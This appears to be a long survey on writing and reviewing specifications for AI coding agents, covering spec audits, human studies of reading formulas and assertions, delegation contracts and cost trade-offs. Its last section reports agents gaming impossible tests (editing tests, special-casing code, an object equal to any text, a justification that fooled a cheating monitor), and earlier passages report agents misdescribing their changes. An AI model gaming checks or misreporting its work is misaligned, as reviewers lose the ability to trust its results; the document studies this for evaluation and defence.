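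False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 Dafny contracts are faulty. At the rates in the table, claimcheck would flag about nine of the faulty ones and seven or eight of the 90 faithful ones. Only a little over half of its warnings would be correct.

Hiding the request from the first model does seem to help, since claimcheck detected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer faults when that model could see it. But the back-translation may be unnecessary with a stronger judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with the advice already averaged 92% to 96%, and adding the back-translation changed this by less than a percentage point. In that comparison, the judge saw both the formula and the description.

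These faults were also easier to find than many real ones, because the researchers created most of them by simple edits. In Isabelle and Rocq, the large majority stated the opposite of the original. Evidence on statements that models wrote themselves is less favourable. Amster and colleagues cite Mathesis, a 2025 study of such statements in Lean, in which back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

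Back-translation can also miss a fault that appears only when the formula runs. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) therefore combines back-translation with testing in a tool called Monty. In one example, a Java method inserts an element into a list, and the requirement is that after an insertion at a valid index, the new element is at that index.

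One candidate formula covered only indexes smaller than the list's size, although inserting at the end is also valid. Its back-translation revealed this gap. Another crashed if the inserted element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. Its back-translation got a perfect score, and only testing exposed the problem. With a small model, Monty raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another.

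### Auditing by hand and by proof

An audit can compare a specification with a second one that someone else wrote from the same request. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) did this for CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. An agent wrote its own specification from the English description, then tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's. If it couldn't, it had to argue that one of the two was wrong or that both were reasonable readings of the description.

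Three agents took part, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers checked Claude's findings by hand and sent them to CLEVER's developers, who accepted every one. Of the 161 human-written specifications, 80 were faulty. In 13 other problems, the description allowed two readings. For example, one problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. CLEVER's specification allowed any order, while the agent's required the original order.

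Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faults. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or helper function, including 13 of the 17 where the fault made the specification looser and 21 of the other 64.

Equivalence proofs have a blind spot of their own. Let P(f, x) mean that program f meets one specification on input x, and Q(f, x) that it meets the other. CLEVER treats the two as equivalent if

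for every f: (P(f, x) for every x) ↔ (Q(f, x) for every x).

If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest ruling them out by also requiring, for each specification, a program that meets it.

Claude wrote specifications that the agents themselves judged defensible for 159 of CLEVER's 161 problems, but it could prove its specification equivalent to CLEVER's for only 67. Those problems involve short, familiar functions. On real repository issues, only 56% of agents' specifications passed an audit.

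*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined human review with proofs to check Lean specifications for exercises from the site LeetCode. Models wrote each postcondition in two forms, a logical one for proofs and an executable one for tests. All the specifications had already passed the tests and been accepted by model judges.

| Check | Problems checked | Problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
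| Proving that the two forms agree | 3,037 | 31 |
| Expert review against the English description | 300 | 21 |
| Proving the reference programs correct | the same 300 | 1 more |

The equivalence proofs found errors that the tests couldn't detect, because in 19 of the 31 problems the fault was in the logical form, which the tests never ran. In nine of the 300 problems reviewed, the reviewer found that both forms contained the same misunderstanding. The equivalence proofs couldn't detect these errors because the two forms agreed with each other. The correctness proofs then caught one error that the reviewer had missed.

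Wang and colleagues later reviewed 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that had passed the tests and judges. They confirmed 90, and all the errors concerned which inputs count as valid. People tend to concentrate on results when they read a specification, so the precondition is worth reviewing separately.

### Five common faults

Every fault makes a specification too loose or too strict for some input. Common causes are forgotten edge cases, misreadings of the prose and traps in the formal language. In the table, the misreading comes from Lahiri's Dafny examples and the other faults come from CLEVER.

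| Fault | What the specification got wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | When converting digits to words, it didn't count repeats | A program may return "One" once for [1, 1] |
| Too strict | It required a rounded result to be almost exact when squared | It rejects 1.73 for √3, because 1.73² is 2.9929 |
| Missing edge case | It required a separator after a number that stands alone | With 0 as the separator, [4] must become [4, 0] |
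| Wrong reading | Asked to remove every element that has duplicates, it kept one copy | [1, 2, 2] must give [1, 2] instead of [1] |
| Language trap | It subtracted lower-case letters from capitals using natural numbers | One capital and three lower-case letters score 0 instead of −2 |

The last fault arises because Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero. The formula looks like ordinary arithmetic, so a reader who doesn't know the rule has no reason to question it. Using integers instead avoids the problem.

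Traps of this kind affected 48 of CLEVER's 80 faulty specifications. The most common, found in 15, was writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". One specification was meant to require that if the divisor is positive, the result is a certain remainder. Instead, it required that the divisor be positive and the result be that remainder, which no program can satisfy when the divisor is zero. Missing brackets caused another 12 faults.

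Claude's own faulty specifications rarely had errors in connectives or brackets and more often lacked a condition. Claude wrote few faulty specifications, but the difference suggests checking the connectives and brackets in specifications written by people, and looking for missing conditions in those written by agents.

### What remains unproved

Each of these checks compares the specification with another imperfect statement of intent. Test cases can be wrong. In the benchmark Lahiri used, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed. Back-translation depends on the original request, so if the request doesn't mention repeated values, a specification that keeps them may pass even though the person wanted each value once. In an audit, the second specification may contain the author's misunderstanding, or the reviewer may share it.

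It helps to compare a specification with statements that are unlikely to contain the same mistake, such as user examples that the agent writing the specification hasn't seen. When they disagree, only the user can decide which is right, and a concrete case is easier to judge than two formulas. When two formulas are both plausible, Monty looks for a situation where they differ and prompts the user to choose the outcome, much as TiCoder does with tests. In Monty's experiments, a program that had access to the correct formula made these choices, so the results don't show how well people would do.

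If the task is to return the elements that two lists share, it would be useful to ask the person whether [4, 5] is an acceptable answer for the lists [5, 4] and [4, 5]. A "yes" rules out a specification that requires the order of the first list. It doesn't show whether the person cares about something that neither candidate specification covers.

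## What a later reviewer can read and check

The person who wrote a request can say whether [4, 5] is an acceptable answer. A colleague who reviews the work next week, or has to change it next year, may have nobody to ask. That colleague needs to know what the person asked for, what the agent had permission to do, what it changed, and what evidence supports the result. For the shared-elements task, a short record would be enough:

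```text
Asked:        Return the values that occur in both lists, each once,
              in any order. Do not change the inputs. The values are
              customer numbers, and a repeat would send a customer
              two letters.
Permitted:    Edit src/shared.py and tests/test_shared.py. Run the tests.
Changed:      src/shared.py (new function)
              tests/test_shared.py (five new tests)
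Evidence:     pytest tests/test_shared.py: 5 passed
Not checked:  Speed on lists of more than 10,000 values
```

The agent can draft this record, but the reviewer shouldn't have to rely on the agent's account. The first two entries can come from the saved request and the agent's settings, the third from the version history, and the fourth from a system that reruns the tests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' descriptions of their pull requests, which are changes proposed for a project to review. Some descriptions understated how much the agent had changed, and others described changes it never made. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had serious mismatches, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge.

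A reviewer who has the code but not the request can miss a bug completely. In three small experiments, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several Python functions and had language models review them without a specification. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much a bug involved conventions of a particular field. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. All five reviews of it criticized the order of the data instead and judged the code correct. The paper calls these experiments contrived, but a human reviewer who didn't know the convention would have had the same problem.

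*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many agent-written pull requests receive no review, and that people who do get involved are often steering the agent rather than checking its code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Over 95% of the comments by AI reviewers concerned defects or improvements, whereas people also asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge about the project. A record of the reasons behind a change could answer some of those questions in advance.

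### Asking the agent for evidence

In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether a more explicit assignment makes an agent's work easier to review. A delegation contract is a document covering the whole assignment, not a condition attached to a function. It states the task, the files and commands the agent may use, the evidence it must return, and how someone will decide whether to accept the work.

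The experiment used a web service of about 600 lines and ten small tasks, such as fixing an expiry check that confused seconds with milliseconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did each task twice, once from an ordinary issue description and once from a delegation contract. Sonnet then repeated the whole set, which gave 30 pairs of runs. Four extra runs combined the contract with a fixed template for the final report, making 64 runs.

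All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the contracts could not make the code measurably more correct. No agent changed a file outside its permitted set. With contracts, the score for how well the evidence supported the work rose from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. The run with a contract scored higher in 22 pairs and lower in none. Agents with contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

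| The agent's report included | Issue description | Contract | Contract and template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The reviewers were also language models. Three instances of Sonnet 4.6 scored each run without being told which kind of assignment the agent had received. Schmalbach discloses that a related Claude model ran the study and drafted the paper. The scores therefore reflect one model family's standard for good evidence, and no person has yet repeated the reviews.

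The two assignments described the same task, but only the contract listed what the report should contain. The table suggests that this list made the difference. No agent wrote a section on remaining risks until the template required one, and then all of them did. A sentence at the end of the issue description, such as "List the files you changed, the commands you ran and anything you didn't check," might have worked just as well, and this would be easy to test.

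Every patch in the study was correct, so the study can't show whether a fuller report helps a reviewer reject a bad patch. A fuller report might even make a bad patch more convincing. In one run that started from an issue description, the agent wrote that four login tests had been failing before its fix, when only two had. Two of the three reviewers noticed the error.

### Understanding every symbol and still missing the fault

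A reviewer has read a specification if they can restate each line in English. To find a fault, they also have to know what the specification should require, and often have to search for a case it handles wrongly.

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example in Dafny in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*. The method `applyDiscount` takes a number and a percentage, and its only postcondition is `0.0 <= res`, which means that the result isn't negative. Most programmers could read that line without help, but for 100 and 20%, it allows results of 20, 80 and a million. Mugnier and colleagues identify a missing condition, that the result should not exceed the original number. Adding it would rule out the million but still allow both 20, the size of the discount, and 80, the reduced price. The code returns 20, although the method's name suggests 80.

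Three groups of researchers have measured how well people do at one or both of these skills.

### Judging the rules of a robot game

Temporal logic adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to ordinary logic. Engineers use it to specify systems that keep running, such as robots and servers. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that described temporal logic formulas as easy for people to interpret, but no paper had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

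Siu and colleagues ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification that limited what the blue team's robots could do. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins the game.
- No plan can meet the specification.
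- Some plan meets the specification and still loses.

After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and received 67 cents for every correct answer. They got an average of 13.6 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%.

More than half of participants' answers were right when the specification guaranteed a win, but fewer than half were right when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer of the shared-elements specification could make the same mistake by confirming that it accepts [4, 5] without checking whether it also accepts [4].

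Translating the logic into English didn't significantly help. The researchers showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and accuracy was similar for all three. Participants liked the English version best, so a reviewer's preference for a notation is poor evidence that they can check it. However, the English version translated each formula symbol by symbol and kept its structure. An explanation that started from the purpose of the rules might have worked better.

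Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity was associated with somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.28), but the thirteen were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be a useful warning.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training could improve people's accuracy. It compared ordinary instruction with active learning, in which people work with the material themselves, and with active learning plus feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first study, but the three groups didn't differ significantly, so the training doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

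### What people think "until" means

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors. The project began after two of them attended a talk that introduced temporal logic with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, then gave the most revealing ones to three more groups. In some questions, participants translated a short formula into English, and in others they translated English into a formula.

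| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing, which is encouraging for a team whose agent writes the formulas. But these were short formulas about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and even researchers with previous experience misread about one in seven. The same few misunderstandings kept recurring:

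| Formula | What it means | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| `Red until Green` | Green comes on at some point, and Red is on up to then | Green may never come on |
| `Red until Green` | The same | Red must go off when Green comes on |
| `Red` | Red is on at the start | Red comes on at some point |
| `Red => X(X(X(Red)))` | If Red is on at the start, it is on three steps later | This applies at every step, not just the first |

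Ordinary English encourages the confusion about "until". Slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast two sentences, one saying that a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full and the other that a robot's motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the robot may well stay in the dock for a while after its battery is full.

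The everyday and formal meanings of "until" differ in a way that can matter in instructions to a coding agent. "Do not deploy until the tests pass" normally allows for the possibility that the tests never pass and the agent never deploys. The formula `not(deploy) until tests_pass` requires the tests to pass eventually, so a careful agent that gives up and leaves the production system alone would violate it. A reviewer who reads "until" in the everyday sense would miss this requirement.

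Greenman and colleagues also showed people a formula with a sequence of states and asked whether the sequence satisfied it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and saw signs that people had more difficulty with sequences that broke the formula, the same bias they saw in their own data.

### An assertion about shared elements

Assertions in Python avoid the unfamiliar notation, but people also have trouble telling when they are wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with a description, working code and a model-written postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition described the function's behaviour accurately. Half of the postconditions were wrong, meaning they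 rejected at least one correct result.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter no better than guessing between two answers. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Experience with Python, assertions or language models made no detectable difference.

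The largest gap was for a version of the shared-elements task in which the function returns the values in ascending order. These are the two postconditions, where `ret` is the result:

```python
# labelled correct
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# labelled incorrect
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
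```

Of the people who saw the first, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the second recognised it as incorrect. The second counts how often a value occurs in the result, not in the first list, so it doesn't remove repeats, although its count of 1 makes it look as if it does. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it builds [1, 1] and rejects the right answer.

| Result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] | Should be | "Correct" postcondition | "Incorrect" postcondition |
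|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | accepted | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 1] | rejected | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | rejected | rejects | rejects |
| [] | rejected | accepts | accepts |

The last row shows that even the "correct" postcondition accepts an empty list, the same fault as in GPT-4's Dafny specification for this task. The study counted a postcondition as correct if it was sound, and participants rated its completeness separately. Those ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs a postcondition could catch. Each postcondition received about 14 answers on average, so the 92% and 10% come from few people. This function also had the widest gap of the 26 in the study.

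The overall rates show how little a reviewer's approval is worth in this setting. Participants approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of a collection is correct, then

share of approved postconditions that are correct = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51) ≈ 59%.

Approval therefore raises the chance that a postcondition is correct from 50% to only 59%, or from 90% to about 93%.

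### Explanations that leave something out

Kaufman and colleagues also tested putting an English explanation beside each postcondition. Some explanations matched the postcondition exactly, while others demanded too much, left something out, or did both. Even exact explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over having none, although people spent longer on the task.

Explanations that left out a condition lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 40% compared with exact explanations, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no explanation. For the first postcondition above, such an explanation might mention that the result is sorted and contains only shared values, but not that each value appears once. The significant results concern only omissions, although the abstract attributes the harm to "low-quality" explanations in general. A machine's translation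 of a formula back into English could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it drops a condition.

In a second study, ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They often compared the description with the postcondition clause by clause, which works well when the two have the same structure. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged a postcondition to be wrong, they had worked through an example that it handled badly, usually to confirm a fault they already suspected. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were incorrect.

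This suggests that a reviewer should look for a counterexample before judging a postcondition. In the first study, people who caught a wrong postcondition spent 123 seconds on it on average, while those who accepted it spent 97. The 26-second difference is less time than it would take to run the condition on an empty list, a repeated value and a missing value.

### How far these results carry over

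Real reviews differ from these experiments in ways that could make them easier or harder. The capture-the-flag task was new to everyone, whereas a reviewer at work may know the system well and remember how it has failed before. Participants in all three studies had to judge by reading, while a colleague reviewing an assertion can also run it, look at the tests and ask the team. Experienced reviewers with enough time can also find faults that automatic checks miss, as the expert who reviewed the LeetCode specifications did.

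However, a function from the assertion study fits on a few lines and has one postcondition. A real change may involve dozens of conditions that depend on each other, and the reviewer may have no accurate description to compare them with. Half of the postconditions in the study were wrong, and participants knew that their job was to judge them, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who has approved the last 40 specifications without a problem.

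The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold elsewhere. The tendency to accept a faulty specification is better supported, since it appeared with robot plans and with Python assertions, among members of the public and professional developers. Neither study compared reading a specification with running it on examples, so the advice to use examples rests on weaker evidence. One source is *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023), conducted at Bosch. A verification tool produced a counterexample, meaning a sequence of events that broke a requirement, and another program explained which requirement and component were at fault. Most of the 13 engineers felt that they understood the problem better and faster with the explanation than from the tool's raw output. The study had no control group, and this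 result depends on the engineers' own sense of understanding, which the other experiments found to be unreliable.

### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Some developers hope to avoid reading agents' code. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) argues that people should write, review and prove properties of the specification, then treat the code as something an agent can regenerate. Monperrus made a similar proposal for his 926-word description of a coding agent.

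Farchi tried this on money transfers in an online bank. The specification mixed English with simple mathematics. Each account belongs to one user and has a balance B. If the source account holds at least the amount f, the transfer subtracts f from that account and adds f to the target account. Otherwise it does nothing. A model, ChatGPT, looked for ambiguities, and Farchi decided how to resolve them. The model then helped prove that a transfer never changes the total amount of money:

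new total = old total − f + f = old total.

The generated program checked this total before and after every transfer. Farchi judged it by its output and never read it line by line.

The approach can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the rule about the total and its proof stayed the same. A reviewer had one more page of specification to read instead of 159 more lines of code. The advantage may be greater for software that programmers have tuned for speed. Amazon's engineers formally specified the system that determines who may access what in its cloud, and *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports their view that a precise formal specification is easier to understand than an optimised implementation.

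Farchi's example also shows what a proof can miss. A later version of the specification was in Z, a formal notation based on set theory. The model included the source user and the source account but left out the condition that the account belongs to that user, so the contract allowed a transfer out of someone else's account. The proof still worked because theft doesn't change the total amount of money. A bank that never carried out any transfers would also keep the total constant. Farchi found the missing condition by reading the contract.

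Another gap is that neither the transfer rule nor the Z contract requires the two accounts to be different. The proof adds up the source and target as separate accounts, so it relies on an unstated assumption that they differ. Suppose an account holds 100 and its owner transfers 30 to the same account. A program that calculates both new balances before storing either will get 70 and 130, and if it stores the 130 last, the account ends up with an extra 30. The run-time check would catch this only if somebody tried such a transfer.

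So careful review can find a fault that a proof does not reveal, as it did with the ownership condition, but the experiments with people give little reason to expect this to happen reliably. Farchi had also written the original specification and knew that accounts had owners, which a later reviewer might not know.

Even a perfect specification doesn't show that the code follows it. Farchi acknowledges that nobody proved the banking program follows its specification, and that one person both wrote the specification and judged the results, without a control group. Chen and colleagues found that agents often failed to follow good specifications for the rebuilt command-line programs.

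Formally verified code still needs review. Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users, who said that verification adds to the reviewer's work. A change can involve the specification, the Dafny code and the code that Dafny generates in another language for daily use. Reviewers with a background in formal methods tended to focus on the specification, while those from software engineering looked at the code that would run. Reviews and tests were among the few chances to catch errors in the specification.

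No experiment has compared how many of the same faults reviewers find when one group reads the specification and another reads the code. Reading code isn't dependable either. In the trial of TiCoder, programmers who only read the candidate programs were wrong more often than right. For now, the case for skipping the code is strongest when a verifier has proved that the code meets the specification and someone has tested the specification on cases it should reject. Without the proof, a reviewer still has to inspect or test the code, especially the parts that move money or delete data.

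### What each form leaves behind

Suppose a year after an agent wrote `shared`, a colleague wants it to keep repeated values. The form of the specification affects what the colleague can find out.

Prose can give later reviewers the reason for the original choice. If they read that the values are customer numbers and that a repeat would send someone two letters, they can ask whether the company still sends letters. But they can't learn from the prose whether the code still does what it describes, because someone may have changed the function without updating the text.

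A structured document gives a later reviewer a list to work through. The reviewer can find `repeats: once` without reading the rest, and compare `may_edit` with the files the agent changed. A validator can confirm that every required field has a permitted value. The reasons for those values will be missing unless somebody added them as comments.

With tests, the colleague can repeat the original check on the current code. If they change the function to keep repeats, `test_repeats` will fail and show the input, the expected [2] and the new result. The failure is a clear warning, but it doesn't explain why the test expects [2]. That value may reflect a firm decision, or only what the program happened to do when an agent wrote the test.

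A contract states what a function guarantees next to the function's code. Someone working on the code that prints the letters can see that `shared` returns each value once, without reading its implementation. But the contract covers only `shared`. Another part of the system could still add the same customer twice, and no condition in `shared` would reveal it.

A formal specification leaves a proof that a computer can recheck after every change. A reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, but they do have to read the list of assumptions and the statement it proves, carefully enough to notice whether it uses `==>` or `<==>`. Two of the Dafny users whom Mugnier and colleagues interviewed make this easier with a tool called Duvet, which copies each requirement from a prose document into a comment beside the matching code. The reviewer can then compare the sentence with the formula, although the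 team has to maintain both.

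## Choosing, combining and maintaining the forms

A team can state the same requirement in prose, in a test and in a contract, but each extra form takes time to write and may later disagree with the others. A procedure for choosing among them can start from the mistakes that matter:

1. List the decisions that would be costly if the agent guessed wrong.
2. For each decision, ask whether a machine can check it and who will have to understand it later.
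3. Choose the lightest form that serves both purposes, meaning the one that takes the least work to write and review.
4. Say which document prevails if two disagree.
5. Decide what to keep after the task.

The decisions in one task often need different forms. The first step, listing those decisions, is the hardest because people leave out what they haven't thought of. An article published by O'Reilly suggests giving the draft to a second agent and asking how a program could meet every written criterion and still defeat the purpose. For the first three tests of `shared`, a good answer would have been the program that ignores the second list.

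### A one-off report script

Suppose a manager wants last quarter's sales by region, once. A wrong guess about which date counts, or about refunds, would produce a believable but false report. A script that changed the sales database would be worse. Only the manager has to understand the request, and a figure that the finance department has already published can serve as a check. A paragraph is enough:

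> Write a script that totals sales by region for July to September 2026. Count each order on the day the customer paid, and subtract refunds. Use the read-only database account. The July total for the Midwest should be $48,210. If you get a different figure, show me the difference. Don't adjust the script to produce $48,210.

The read-only account enforces the most important rule, so nobody has to rely on the agent to obey it. The manager should withhold a second published figure from the agent and compare it with the program's result, because an agent can fit a program to answers it has seen, as happened with the memorising compiler in SpecBench. If the figures differ, the manager shouldn't assume that either the paragraph or the published total is right, since finance may have counted orders by a different date.

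Afterwards, the manager can keep the paragraph as a comment at the top of the script. If somebody runs the script again next quarter, it is no longer a one-off, and the July figure should become a proper test.

### A refund rule in a payment service

A refund rule runs for years and pays out real money, and several groups of people need to understand it. This table takes its decisions through the second and third steps:

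| Decision | Can a machine check it? | Who must understand it? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days from delivery | Yes | Support staff and programmers | Prose, with tests for days 30 and 31 |
| Refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid | Yes, for every order | Programmers and auditors | Prose, property-based test and contract |
| A repeated request pays only once | Yes, if each request has an ID | Programmers | Test, and a database rule that rejects a used ID |
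| Staff may make exceptions for hardship | Only that someone recorded a reason | Support staff | Prose, with a required field for the reason |

The contract for the second decision has to cover simultaneous requests. Suppose a customer paid $100 and two different requests for $60 refunds arrive at the same moment. If the service checks both requests before recording either refund, both will pass the precondition and the service will pay out $120. To prevent this, the service has to lock the order while it checks and pays. A test that sends one request at a time would never reveal the problem, so the specification should state this requirement explicitly.

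### When more specification pays for itself

Whether the refund rule also deserves a contract or a proof depends on what a mistake would cost. All the figures below are invented. An hour of work costs $100, and the loss is everything the company would pay if a faulty rule reached customers, including wrong payments and repairs. Then

expected cost = labour + chance of a costly error × loss.

| Specification | Writing | Review | Labour | Chance of a costly error |
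|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.5 h | 1 h | $150 | 10% |
| Prose and tests | 2 h | 1.5 h | $350 | 4% |
| Prose, tests and a contract | 3 h | 2 h | $500 | 2% |
| All of these and a formal proof | 12 h | 6 h | $1,800 | 1% |

The cheapest choice changes as the loss grows:

| Specification | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $5,000 | Loss of $20,000 | Loss of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | **$250** | $650 | $2,150 | $20,150 |
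| Prose and tests | $390 | **$550** | $1,150 | $8,350 |
| Prose, tests and a contract | $520 | $600 | **$900** | $4,500 |
| All of these and a formal proof | $1,810 | $1,850 | $2,000 | **$3,800** |

The break-even loss is the cost of the extra labour divided by the reduction in the chance of error. Tests cost $200 more than prose alone and reduce the chance of error by six percentage points, so they pay for themselves once an error would lose more than $200 / 0.06, or about $3,300. The contract pays for itself above $7,500 and the proof above $130,000.

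These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If a stronger agent made every error five times rarer, each threshold would be five times higher, and for a loss of $20,000 the team should drop the contract and keep only prose and tests. If an agent drafted the formal specification and cut its writing time from twelve hours to two, the proof would be worth its cost for losses above $30,000. That assumes a reviewer still catches the mistakes in the draft. If the reviewer approved it too readily and the chance of error stayed at 2%, the proof would never be worth its cost. This could happen, since programmers in the experiment with Python assertions approved about half of the faulty ones.

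The table also covers only one change to the rule. At a loss of $1,000, tests cost $140 more than prose alone the first time. If later changes take the same labour either way and the tests still apply, the tests save $60 on each change and recover the extra $140 by the third later change. An average is also a poor guide for a company that a single large loss would ruin, so such a company may sensibly spend more than the table indicates.

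### Deleting old branches in a shared repository

"Delete the old branches" doesn't specify which branches are old or what should happen to work that exists nowhere else. An agent that guesses may destroy a colleague's work, and vague targets of this kind caused the most damage in UnderSpecBench. Tests that run after the deletion are too late to prevent this, and a proof that the deletion script follows its instructions wouldn't show that nobody needs the branches it deletes.

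The decisions here are individual names, so the lightest suitable form is a list that both a person and a script can read. An agent with read-only access first drafts it:

```yaml
delete:
  - name: login-2024
    last_commit: 8f3c2a1
    all_commits_in_main: true
  - name: new-search
    last_commit: 41be07d
    all_commits_in_main: false
```

A person then removes from the list every branch that should stay. In this list, `new-search` contains commits that are not in the main branch, so someone should ask its owner before it is deleted. A short script that the agent can't edit deletes the branches still on the approved list. It skips any branch whose last commit has changed since the approval, because a colleague has added work to it.

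The approved list overrides the original request, and the server's protection of branches such as `main` overrides the list. The team should keep the list after the deletion, because they can recreate a branch from a commit's ID for as long as the server still stores the commit.

### When the tests contradict the request

When the refund rule is written in several forms, two of them can disagree. Suppose the company extends the refund period from 14 to 30 days. If someone updates the prose but misses an old test that requires the service to refuse a refund on day 20, the agent can't satisfy both the prose and the test.

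Such conflicts occur without sabotage. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests, some too narrow and some too wide, in a benchmark that OpenAI had built to exclude faulty tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what coding agents do when tests conflict with the written request. The researchers had a model alter the tests for 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming puzzles. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires the right result and another requires a different result for the same input. The researchers discarded altered repository tests that the developers' own fix could pass. The instructions told agents to put the written request ahead of the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating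 the request or tampering with the tests.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting repository tasks and 76% of the one-off tasks. The one-off tasks are closer to the refund example, where a single outdated test passes only if the answer is wrong.

Some agents edited the tests although the instructions forbade it, and others got around the tests without editing them. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude Opus 4.1 made a program prefer outdated settings that it had been told to replace, and justified this as backward compatibility. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation.

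The instructions had a large effect on the puzzles but a small one on the repository tasks. Giving the agent a way to stop had a large effect there, at least for OpenAI's models.

| Conflicting tasks | What changed | GPT-5's rate before | GPT-5's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Told to stop and explain flawed tests | 92% | 1% |
| Repository issues | Told to stop and explain flawed tests | 66% | 54% |
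| Repository issues | Could also end the run by flagging the task for a person | 54% | 9% |

Without the flag, an agent that submitted an honest solution received a message that tests had failed and had to try again, up to a limit of ten submissions. This may explain why telling it to stop had so little effect on the repository tasks. The flag lowered the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but lowered it much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

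Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases into the program.

### Rates in 2026

Newer models don't show a simple trend. *ALEval* repeated the conflicting puzzles with six models from 2026 and found rates from 2% to 92%. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on conflicted repository tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems, with and without a prompt that discourages cheating.

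| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% |
| Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 81% |
| Conflicting puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| Conflicted repository tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% |
| Anthropic's problems, no added prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% |
| Anthropic's problems, with prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| Anthropic's problems, no added prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
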